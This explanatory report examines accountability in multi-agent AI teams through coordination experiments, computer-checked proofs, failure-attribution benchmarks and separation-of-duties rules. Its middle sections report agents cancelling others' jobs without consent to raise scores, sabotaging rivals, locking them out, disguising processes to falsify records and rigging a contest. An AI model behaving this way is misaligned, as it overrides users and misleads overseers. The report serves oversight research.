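| Separate agents with an unguided leader | 38% | 44% |
| No leader, but agents know the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| No leader; agents know the priorities and must drop the last item | 83% | 95% |
| Leader, known priorities, and the last item dropped at the start | 95% | 96% |
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |

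A leader without guidance made the results worse, while agents that knew the priorities could do very well with no leader. Each of the three arrangements with known priorities had only four or five runs, so the smaller differences between them may be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that these teams needed a decision about which work mattered most, and that a person could supply it in one sentence without appointing a leader.

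In a third setting, agents placed group orders or made group bookings in which one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. Allowing only a leader to place the order helped no more than trying again. With Opus 5, the request was met in 47 per cent of reruns with a leader and 46 per cent without one. When the software prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73 per cent of reruns succeeded.

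The reason also matters for accountability. In at least 94 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But the request had entered that agent's working context, the text it could draw on, in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. An investigator who saw the message in a record might conclude that the agent had ignored it, when the agent had never read it. The execution log needs to show when a message entered an agent's context as well as when another agent sent it.

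The budget setting also shows that good results can hide conduct people would object to. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that looked only at the score might encourage it. An AI judge decided whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgements.

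Giving only the leader permission to alter jobs would prevent this kind of interference between the other agents and make a cancelled job easy to trace. In the experiment, the agents knew that the leader was acting for a named, fictional person who was in charge that night. With a similar arrangement, a real researcher whose job received nothing would know whom to ask why. This would be useful even if the leader did not improve the results.

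### Three agents with incompatible assignments

Anthropic also tested a situation missing from the budget experiment, in which one person's request inherently made another's impossible. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use at a time, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

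All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. Agents began to sabotage one another's work, for example by shutting down rival programs or locking other agents out of the machine. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group contained the runs that never reached a settlement.

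Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the more powerful Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, though, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster, and that they did not always cooperate better.

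Each agent kept one clear assignment from start to finish, so in that sense the team's roles were fixed and unambiguous. Clear roles didn't prevent conflict because the assignments were incompatible and no one compared them. The agents' permissions made the conflict worse. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full control of the shared machine and could use it to remove the others' access. If only one agent, or a person, had been able to replace the running program, the others could still have disagreed but could not have fought over the program in the same way.

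Some agents also disguised their software as another agent's or as a routine part of the system. This is especially damaging to accountability because it can make the records wrong, not just incomplete. Someone checking the shared machine for the cause of a failure could find a program that appeared to belong to an innocent agent, and might shut that agent down while the culprit continued.

Anthropic quotes agents planning these disguises in their reasoning, so each agent's execution log could expose them. The logs must be stored where the agents cannot alter them, and the system itself should attach an identity to each action instead of relying on the name that a program gives. Even then, an agent that took over another's account might leave a false trail. Anthropic studied the agents' behaviour but did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct it afterwards.

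In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents left a more honest record. They apologised in notes attached to their changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version ran best. The Rust agent thought about which tests would look neutral while favouring its own version, and the losing agents gave up the work their users had asked for. The contest ended the fight, but the users whose instructions conflicted had no say in the decision and would be entitled to ask why their agents had agreed to it.

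### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proof avoids some of these problems because a program can check every result. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages that experts took months to check. For a computer to check a proof, someone must rewrite it in a language such as Lean, including even the obvious steps. Teams of Claude agents did this twice in 2026, organised differently each time.

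Anthropic published the first of these proofs in September. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared graph that links each mathematical statement to the smaller ones needed to prove it. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on and choose one. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform, says that agents without it had also duplicated work.

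The graph seems to have replaced much of a coordinator's work. Agents did not need anyone to tell them what was left, and a researcher gave only occasional advice about priorities. The agents also checked one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent also noticed that a step another had expected to take days depended on a result that the project expected to take months.

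*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, describes the second run. This time the agents had a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead had to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents organised everything else themselves, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

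An agent claims a task by finding one that is unclaimed and writing its own name against it. Cursor's locks were meant to stop two agents from doing this to the same task at the same moment. A database handles the problem with transactions, which group several steps so that they all succeed or all fail. It can accept the first claim and refuse the second without making hundreds of other agents wait for a single shared file. Martin cites this ability to handle simultaneous changes from 1,000 agents as one reason for choosing a database.

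| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | A research model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| How agents got work | Chose it from the shared graph | Took assignments from the lead and claimed tasks in a database |
| Direction during the run | Occasional advice from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
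| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About a third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |

The November team was about nine times as fast, but this is weak evidence that having a lead helps. It also had far more agents and a newer model, and Anthropic gave it a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove, and 47 results already proved in the earlier project. The September team received only a one-line statement of the theorem, although it could use existing libraries of mathematics. Nobody ran 1,000 agents with the same material and no lead, so the effect of the hierarchy is unknown.

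The two runs show that very large teams can succeed with quite different arrangements. Both had a reliable shared record of what was finished and what remained, which Anthropic's early attempts lacked. Cursor's planners and workers also did much better once they had shared documents and a better system for recording changes. In all these projects, agents could move from task to task as long as the others could find out the state of the work.

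A proof checker greatly reduces the need to know who did what. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whichever agent wrote it. A careless agent can waste time, but it cannot get a false step into the finished proof unless Lean has a fault. Two independent checking programs also confirmed the September proof. If a similar team wrote a login page, the company would have no such guarantee, and an investigator would have to find which agent and which step caused a failure.

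Lean cannot check whether the agents proved the statement that people wanted, so a correct proof of the wrong statement would pass. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. Most software cannot be fully specified in one line. The SQLite manual alone is 835 pages long, and misinterpreting one of them could cause a fault that someone has to trace.

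Lean would accept a valid proof even from an agent that had broken into another system to get more computing power, so in the November run Anthropic used separate controls for the agents' behavior. Each agent worked in a closed environment with no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions.

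## Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

When a team of agents fails at work that no proof checker can verify, somebody has to read the execution log and find the mistake that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and since 2025 they have tested how well AI models can do it. The tests directly measure whether an investigator can trace a failure to an agent, which is one part of accountability. They do not measure whether anyone then corrects the mistake or answers for it.

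### The Who&When benchmark and the decisive error

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and several other institutions released Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing failures to agents, in May 2025. It contains 184 execution logs of failed tasks, mostly questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Captain-Agent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the logs. The other 58 came from hand-designed teams such as Magentic-One, in which a coordinator directs a fixed set of specialists. Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the step at which it went wrong and an explanation. The failure types in the Cemri taxonomy instead describe how a team failed.

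To choose the step, the experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. As a formula, the decisive step *d* is

*d* = min { *t* : Ω(*R*) = 0 and Ω(*R*ₜ) = 1 }

where *R* is the failed run and *R*ₜ is the run as it would have gone if the agent had not made its mistake at step *t*. Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Everything before step *t* stays the same, and the agents carry on from the corrected step. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step *d*.

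Suppose a company's software contract renews on 1 March 2027, and a manager asks a team of agents for the last day the company can cancel. The log of the agents' work has six steps.

| Step | Agent | Role | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Coordinator | Asks agent 2 to find the notice period |
| 2 | Agent 2 | Researcher | Reads the contract and reports a notice period of 30 days |
| 3 | Agent 3 | Writer | Counts back 30 days and drafts a memo giving 30 January as the last day |
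| 4 | Agent 1 | Coordinator | Makes agent 2 the checker, because agent 4, the usual checker, is busy |
| 5 | Agent 2 | Checker | Compares the memo with its own earlier report and approves it |
| 6 | Agent 3 | Writer | Sends the memo to the manager |

The contract requires 90 days' notice, so the last day to cancel was 1 December, and the company missed it. The 30-day period applied only to removing individual users. Step 1 contains no mistake. If agent 2 had reported 90 days at step 2, agent 3 would have counted back to the right date, so step 2 is the decisive error and agent 2 is the responsible agent. A careful check at step 5 would also have prevented the missed deadline, but step 2 came first.

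### Three ways to search a log

The Who&When paper tests three ways of having a model find the decisive error. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it blames. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

Halving needs at most three decisions for the contract log, and six for a log of 50 steps. But after one wrong decision, the search never returns to the half that contains the error. Reading step by step can miss an error that looks plausible. A model that reaches step 2 without having seen the contract will probably move on, because a notice period of 30 days looks normal.

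*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from the original tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent about 51 to 54 per cent of the time and the right step only about 13 per cent. Step-by-step reading was the best of the three methods at finding the exact step. Average accuracy on the exact step fell from around 15 per cent for logs of ten steps to almost zero for logs of nearly 100.

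Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because the same agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the contract log, a model that blamed agent 2 for step 5 would be marked correct on the agent under Who&When's labels.

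### What fuller logs add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If the contract case were logged this way, an investigator would see agent 2's report of 30 days but not the contract, and could not tell whether agent 2 had misread the contract or received an outdated copy. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 Who&When cases and judged that in at least 21 per cent of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

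TraceElephant is a benchmark with fuller logs. A program between the agents and the language model recorded every request and reply without altering the agents. Each log includes the text each agent received, its outputs, the results from its tools, and information about the team, such as its members and their instructions. The benchmark's 220 failed runs come from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which is a single agent that repairs software.

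Chen and colleagues gave the logs to an investigating agent that could open the record of any step. They then removed parts of the logs to see what difference it made.

| What the investigating agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and information about the team | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| The full log | 66% | 30% |
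| The full log and the ability to replay the run | 67% | 33% |

The full log raised both scores by 12 or 13 percentage points. The inputs and the team information helped much more together than either did alone, perhaps because an investigator needs to know both what an agent saw and what it was supposed to do. The investigating agent also knew the correct answer to the failed task. When Chen and colleagues withheld that answer, accuracy with the full log fell to 59 per cent for identifying the agent and 26 per cent for identifying the step. Most of their tests used GPT-4o, an older model, so current models may do better.

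Replay improved identification of the exact step by about three points. The investigating agent named up to three suspects, restarted the system, and changed the input at the suspect step to steer the agent away from its mistake. It then checked the next three steps for improvement. It did not let the task finish, so it did not test whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If another agent has the job of catching a mistake, failure is not inevitable until that agent misses it. By this definition, the decisive error in the contract log is step 5. Applying the definition requires knowing that agent 2 was the checker at that point and so had a duty to catch the mistake.

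### Dependency graphs and counterfactual tests

Several newer methods try to work out how a mistake spread before deciding where it began. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model list the suspicious steps and then draw a dependency graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one step to another means that the first helped to bring about the second. An arrow from step *p* to step *q* has to pass three tests:

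- *p* came before *q*.
- *q* would not have happened without *p*.
- *p* was enough to make *q* a plausible result.

In the contract log, an arrow would run from step 2 to step 3, because the writer used the researcher's figure. The model uses the finished graph to choose a main suspect.

DCFA then tests the suspect and the steps connected to it. The model writes a corrected version of the log. For each step *i*, it joins the corrected steps up to *i* to the original steps after it, and predicts how the task would end. *S*(*i*) measures how close this predicted ending is to the correct answer, so the benefit of correcting step *i* is

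Δ*S*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

The search follows the arrows forwards and backwards from the main suspect as long as it finds steps with a positive benefit. The model then picks the decisive error from the steps the search collected.

Correcting step 1 of the contract log would change nothing, while correcting step 2 should produce a large benefit. But correcting step 2 would also leave the joined log with a 90-day notice period followed by a calculation that still uses 30 days. Because DCFA does not rerun the agents, the model has to predict what agent 3 would have done with the right figure.

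Across six models, DCFA found the exact step in an average of 45 per cent of the Captain-Agent logs and 21 per cent of the longer logs from hand-designed systems. The best earlier method averaged 32 and 17 per cent. Most of the gain on the Captain-Agent logs came from the graph, and the counterfactual tests added only 1.9 points. The gain on the hand-designed systems' logs was smaller, and the tests contributed most of it, adding 3.5 points. The tests also increased the running time from about 32 seconds to about 300.

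*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported higher accuracy a month later. DeFA also builds a graph, and traces how later steps used, worsened or corrected each suspected mistake. It reads a long log one segment at a time, alongside summaries of the other segments. In one Who&When log, an agent found a table of film earnings, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the team answered that two rankings had five films in common, when they had six. DeFA attributed the error to the second agent because the film was in the table that agent had received.

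Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with the three original methods on all 184 Who&When logs. These results are for GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA did best.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DCFA's best result on the same logs works out at about 43 per cent accuracy in identifying the exact step, with a different model and with access to the correct answers.

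DeFA finds the exact step almost three times as often as whole-log reading, but gets within three steps of it only slightly more often. A developer willing to read the surrounding steps may therefore do nearly as well with the simpler method. An approximate location is less useful when roles change quickly. In the contract log, agent 2 was a researcher at step 2 and a checker at step 5.

A graph shows where a piece of information came from, but not whether the agent that received it used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to judge whether the receiving agent in selected handoffs introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the contract log, agent 2 introduced the error by misreading the contract, and agent 3 passed it on by faithfully using the reported figure. Agent 2 later approved the memo without going back to the source. On four sets of logs, these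 judgements improved accuracy in identifying the exact step by 2.4 to 3.4 points over a graph alone.

### How far to trust these results

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run and then inserts a single error. It keeps only the runs that fail because of that error, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the correct label does not depend on an expert's opinion. On 300 of the text logs, DeFA found the exact step containing the error 80.3 per cent of the time.

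Inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. BLADE located 80.9 per cent of the inserted errors in Magentic-One logs but only 31.0 per cent of the errors in the hand-designed part of Who&When, which is also based on Magentic-One. Differences in log length may explain some of the gap. Some of the Who&When Pro logs also involve only one agent, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes them from its tests because attribution on them is already nearly perfect. The lower scores are probably a better guide to what a company could expect after a real failure in a team of agents.

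Even experts sometimes disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the steps they thought had caused each of 289 failures, and they differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code. A benchmark with one correct answer per log will therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong. The researchers suggest ranking the steps by how many experts blame them. For the contract log, this ranking might include steps 2, 4 and 5.

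A more basic objection is that reading a log cannot prove what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator should restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let the agents continue. For the contract log, this would mean returning to step 3, giving agent 3 a notice period of 90 days, and checking whether the resulting memo was correct.

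Such a rerun is useful only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on a program that used no AI model and whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved its state at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. They found no reported measurement of agreement with the original run for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including the one used with TraceElephant.

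### Which agent, which role and who allowed the change

In the contract log, agent 2 made the mistake and then missed it, so that agent was at fault under both definitions of the decisive error.

The two definitions attribute the failure to different roles. Under the Who&When definition, agent 2 failed as a researcher at step 2, and the remedy might be better instructions for reading contracts. Under the TraceElephant definition, it failed as a checker at step 5, and the remedy might be a rule that checkers must open the original document. If agent 4 had been free to do the check and had missed the mistake, the two definitions would also have attributed the failure to different agents.

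At step 4, agent 1 allowed the change of role that removed the company's independent check. Neither definition identifies this as the decisive error, because the mistake already existed and agent 2 could still have caught it. An investigator who followed the wrong figure through the log would go from step 2 to step 3 and then to step 5, and might not look at step 4.

An experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp gives some reason to think the change mattered. Models read identical wrong claims, presented either as their own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. They explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims did not appear to be their own. These were single claims in mathematics and logic, so the effect on a contract review may be smaller. To find out whether the change mattered here, the company could rerun the log from step 4 many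 times, with agent 2 checking in half of the runs and agent 4 in the other half, and count how often each caught the mistake.

Agent 1 could make the change only because someone had given it permission to reassign the checker or had never thought to forbid it. In the benchmarks, "responsible agent" means the agent that acted at the decisive step. But the company or the manager who approved the set-up has to explain the missed deadline, and no attribution method will identify either from a log that contains only the agents' messages. Wang and colleagues present DCFA as a tool to help people analyse failures, not as an automatic way to judge anyone or hold them accountable.

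Fluid roles also make accurate attribution more important, because identifying the agent is no longer enough to identify its role, and an investigator has to find the step as well. DeFA's best results on Who&When give an idea of the difference. If every agent had a fixed role, DeFA would have found the role whenever it found the agent, or 72.3 per cent of the time. If every agent had changed role after each step, DeFA could be relied on to find the role only when it found the exact step, or 52.7 per cent of the time. Most teams with fluid roles would fall in between. This is a calculation from results on existing logs, and nobody has tested it on teams with fluid roles.

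### What a log must record when roles change

The contract case suggests four things that a log needs when roles are fluid.

| Record | Entry at step 5 of the contract log | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity for each agent | Agent 2 | The checker was also the researcher |
| The role held at that step | Checker, with permission to approve memos | Agent 2 had a duty to catch the mistake |
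| Who changed the role, and why | Agent 1, at step 4, because agent 4 was busy | The company had lost its independent check |
| The inputs the agent saw | The memo and agent 2's earlier report, but not the contract | The approval did not rest on the source |

Existing tools may not record the first of these correctly. The program that prepares the TraceElephant logs takes each agent's name from markers such as "Planner:" at the start of a message, and gives every new name a new identity. This works if each agent keeps the same name. If a team labelled its messages by role, agent 2 would appear as two agents, "Researcher" and "Checker", and the approval would look independent. The system that runs the agents should assign the identities itself, which would also guard against disguises like those in Anthropic's test with incompatible assignments. If the coordinator had started a fresh copy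 of agent 2 to do the checking, the copy would need its own identity and a note that both ran on the same model.

The entry for the role should include the title and the instructions and permissions in force at that step. A TraceElephant log contains one description of the team's members, instructions and tools for the whole run, and no separate entry for a change of role. An investigator might still find the change in the messages an agent received, but would have to know to look for it.

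The reason for the change affects the remedy. If agent 4 was busy, the company might add a second checker or make the memo wait. If agent 1 chose agent 2 because agent 2 had already read the contract, the coordinator needs a rule against letting agents check their own work. The entry should also identify the person or written rule that gave agent 1 authority to make the change, so that the log leads to someone who can answer for it.

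Of the four, only the inputs have direct experimental support. Removing them from the TraceElephant logs cut accuracy at identifying the responsible agent from 66 to 56 per cent, and the responsible step from 30 to 19 per cent. Removing information about the team had a similar effect, but this included instructions, tools and system design as well as roles, so the result does not show how much the roles contributed. The case for recording lasting identities and role changes is based on reasoning from examples like this one.

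Recording every input also risks exposing customers' details or trade secrets, which may appear in the text that agents receive. Chen and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages or replacing them with hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. A hash could later prove which version of a contract agent 2 had received, but only if the company still had a copy to compare it with, because an investigator could not read the contract from the hash.

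### Comparisons between fixed and changing teams

None of these studies varied how fluid the roles were and measured the effect on attribution. The closest comparison is in TraceElephant, between Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and Magentic-One, which keeps the same specialists. With full logs, the investigating agent found the right agent in 67.1 per cent of Captain-Agent's failures and 67.0 per cent of Magentic-One's, and the right step in 30.6 and 30.8 per cent respectively.

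This is mildly reassuring about teams that change from task to task, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Magentic-One's decisive errors came mostly near the start of a run, when its coordinator was planning the work, while Captain-Agent's were spread throughout. Magentic-One's early errors were very hard to find, and the investigating agent located 8 per cent of those in the first third of a run, compared with 52 per cent in the last third. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of an agent changing role mid-task, as agent 2 did.

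In the BLADE results, Guo and colleagues found the exact step at fault in 65.4 per cent of MetaGPT's failures, compared with 80.9 per cent for Magentic-One and 56.6 per cent for DyLAN, a system in which agents debate. MetaGPT's errors were not the easiest to trace, even though its fixed roles and standard documents ought to help. However, the logs and inserted errors also differed between the systems, so the ranking is weak evidence about roles. MetaGPT's scores for the agent and the step were identical, probably because each agent in its pipeline usually acts only once, so identifying the agent also identifies the role and the step.

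A fairer test would give the same agents the same tasks twice, once with fixed roles and once with roles that change during the work. Researchers could insert errors, as Who&When Pro did, using the same error in both sets of runs, and measure how often an investigator identified the agent, step and role responsible. Repeating the test with the role changes deleted from the logs would show how much those entries help.

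## Separation of duties in payment systems and coding assistants

In the contract example, agent 2 misread the notice period, then became the checker and approved a memo based on that mistake. Businesses guard against this in payments with separation of duties. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) names it as one of two main defences against fraud and error in commercial computing, along with letting people change records only through approved programs.

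Separation of duties is needed because a computer cannot verify whether the goods on an invoice arrived. If one employee records the invoice and another confirms the delivery, a false payment requires both of them to be dishonest or mistaken. Research on such rules mostly covers permissions, and therefore who could have stopped a mistake. It offers much less evidence on the quality of the work or how easily someone could trace an error afterwards.

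### One invoice under three rules

Over the years, security researchers developed several versions of the rule, which Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, collected and compared. Suppose a company has a team of agents, some preparing invoices for payment and others approving them. Three versions give different results when an agent changes role:

- **Static separation:** no agent may ever hold both roles.
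- **Simple dynamic separation:** an agent may hold both roles, but not at the same time.
- **History-based separation:** an agent may hold both roles, but may not approve an invoice that it prepared.

At 9:00, agent 1, a preparer, enters invoice 481 for $8,400. At 9:10, the coordinator tries to change agent 1's role to approver. At 9:15, agent 1 asks to approve invoice 481 and also invoice 482, which agent 2 prepared.

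| Rule | Agent 1 becomes an approver | Agent 1 approves its own invoice | Agent 1 approves agent 2's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Simple dynamic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| History-based | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

The static rule is safe, but it also blocks a harmless approval, that of agent 2's invoice by agent 1. The simple dynamic rule prevents nothing here. Agent 1 gave up one role before taking the other, so the rule allowed it to prepare and approve the same payment. Simon and Zurko point out the same weakness for human staff. The history-based rule refuses only the request that would leave an invoice handled by a single agent.

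The simple dynamic rule places no restriction on many AI teams. If ρ(*a*, *t*) gives each agent *a* one role at each time *t*, no agent ever holds two roles at once, so any sequence of role changes complies. A company could truthfully report full compliance even if one agent handled every invoice from start to finish.

Static separation can also stop staff from helping with each other's work, as *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) illustrates with a purchasing department. A clerk records each invoice, a purchasing officer checks it against the goods and the agreed price, and a supervisor authorises payment. In practice, a purchasing officer will record invoices when they pile up, and a supervisor may check a complicated one. But no one checks an invoice they recorded or authorises one they checked. Nash and Poland therefore proposed that a person may perform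 a step on an item only if they have permission for that kind of step and have done no other step on the same item.

Nash and Poland's rule is stricter than history-based separation when a task has more than two steps. In Simon and Zurko's general definition of history-based separation, nobody may perform all the steps of a task on the same item, so one agent could record and check an invoice as long as another authorised it. Nash and Poland would require three agents. A designer has to decide which steps need different agents, and for a payment, it is essential to separate preparing from approving.

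### What the record must contain

To apply a history-based rule, the system has to remember who did what. Simon and Zurko describe this memory as a table with three dimensions, which can be written as

*H*(*a*, action, item) = 1 if agent *a* has performed that action on that item, and 0 if it has not.

An agent *a* with permission to approve may approve invoice *i* only if *H*(*a*, prepare, *i*) = 0 and some other authorised agent has prepared it. The agent's current role matters only because it carries the permission to approve. What agent 1 did at 9:00 still restricts what it can approve at 9:15, even if its role has changed, so a team can have fluid roles and still separate duties.

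This works only if the table records lasting identities rather than role names. The system needs those identities before the payment goes out, whereas the investigator in the contract example needed them after the failure.

The table also has to cover the right items. In the contract example, agent 3 drafted the memo, and agent 2 supplied the figure in it but never worked on the memo itself. A rule tied to the memo alone would therefore have let agent 2 approve it. Simon and Zurko's definition allows for this because it covers a collection of items as well as a single one. The collection for the contract would include agent 2's report, and for an invoice it might include the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details.

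Items can change after someone has approved them. Nash and Poland label each item with the name of the person who performed each step. If a later change makes a step invalid, the system clears that name and someone has to repeat the step. If agent 2 corrected invoice 481 from $8,400 to $84,000 after its approval, the approval would lapse.

Staff shortages make any such rule harder to follow. At lunchtime, the only supervisor in the office may already have checked the invoice that now needs authorising. Nash and Poland propose that another qualified person repeat the check and take over responsibility for it, which frees the supervisor to authorise the payment. The new name replaces the old one in the label, so a separate log should keep both.

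AI teams can often start another agent instead, but they can still run short. The coordinator in the contract example made agent 2 the checker because agent 4 was busy. A history-based rule covering the report and the memo would have required the coordinator to wait or find a different checker.

Nash and Poland also describe a handheld device that banks used to authorise payment messages, with several thousand units in use. A clerk typed in the payment without logging in. Two officers from separate groups then approved it under their own passwords. The clerks could remain anonymous because the officers answered for the accuracy of whatever they approved. Even if one officer had also typed in the payment, a second person would still have had to approve it. Auditors widely accepted the device, though Nash and Poland give no figures on how much fraud it prevented. A company could organise agents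 in a similar way, with any agent preparing payments and two named people approving them, though this would require more human work.

### Whether two copies of one model are two parties

Suppose agent 1 prepares an invoice and agent 2 approves it, and both run on the same model. Their permissions are separate if each has its own identity and neither can perform the other's step. This protects the company when only one of them fails. If a malicious instruction in a supplier's email misleads agent 1, agent 1 still cannot release the payment, and agent 2 may never see the email.

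Independent judgement is a different kind of protection from separate permissions. If agent 1 overlooks that the supplier has billed twice for the same delivery, the company needs agent 2 to notice, but agent 2 may overlook it too, even if it has permission to stop the payment.

Simon and Zurko addressed a related problem, that one person may have several computer accounts, and argued that duties must be separated between people, not merely between accounts. Their software grouped each person's accounts, but administrators had to ensure that the groups were complete. By the same reasoning, two agents that one employee launches and instructs may count as one party, while agents that two departments run separately may count as two. This is a sensible test for fraud because it depends on who controls the agents, but it does not help with honest mistakes that both agents make because they share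 a model.

Evidence on shared mistakes comes from tests of models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured how often their errors coincided. They estimate how many independent judges a group is worth as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ̄)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small models, each prompted in two different ways, served as ten judges. With an average correlation of 0.21, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Applying the formula to two reviewers gives these values:

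| Two reviewers with errors correlated like those of | Correlation | Worth in independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whose errors are unrelated | 0 | 2.00 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| The same small model trained twice with different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 | 1.44 to 1.47 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.5, on average | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Judges whose errors always coincide | 1 | 1.00 |

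These values measure how much independent information the reviewers provide, not how often a pair will decide correctly. The probability that both are wrong is easier to interpret. The three leading models each chose the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time. If two such reviewers erred independently, both would be wrong in 0.6 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula used earlier for MetaGPT's engineer and tester gives 4.8 per cent.

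No pair in the table consists of two copies of the same model. Such copies probably share even more errors than two separately trained versions, though giving them different instructions and documents might reduce the overlap.

Buying the second model from another company is only a limited remedy for shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. An older study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found substantially more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also more among accurate models in general. Small models' mistakes are more independent but also much more frequent. The small models in Hossain's test were right only about two thirds of the time.

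A fresh copy of the same model does have an advantage over an agent that changes role, because models tend to judge their work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found this in *Self-Attribution Bias* when they asked ten models to judge their own code and other actions, either in that conversation or in a new one. In one test, a planted instruction led models to write code with a security hazard, and they were five times as likely to approve it in the original conversation as in a new one.

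In another test, the models rated their own fixes for software problems. When they did so in a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model gave the rating later in the original conversation, and to 89 per cent when it gave the rating in the same reply as the code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did not produce the bias. Agent 1 would therefore be a poor approver of its own invoice if it kept its conversation when it changed role, and a copy with a new conversation should do better.

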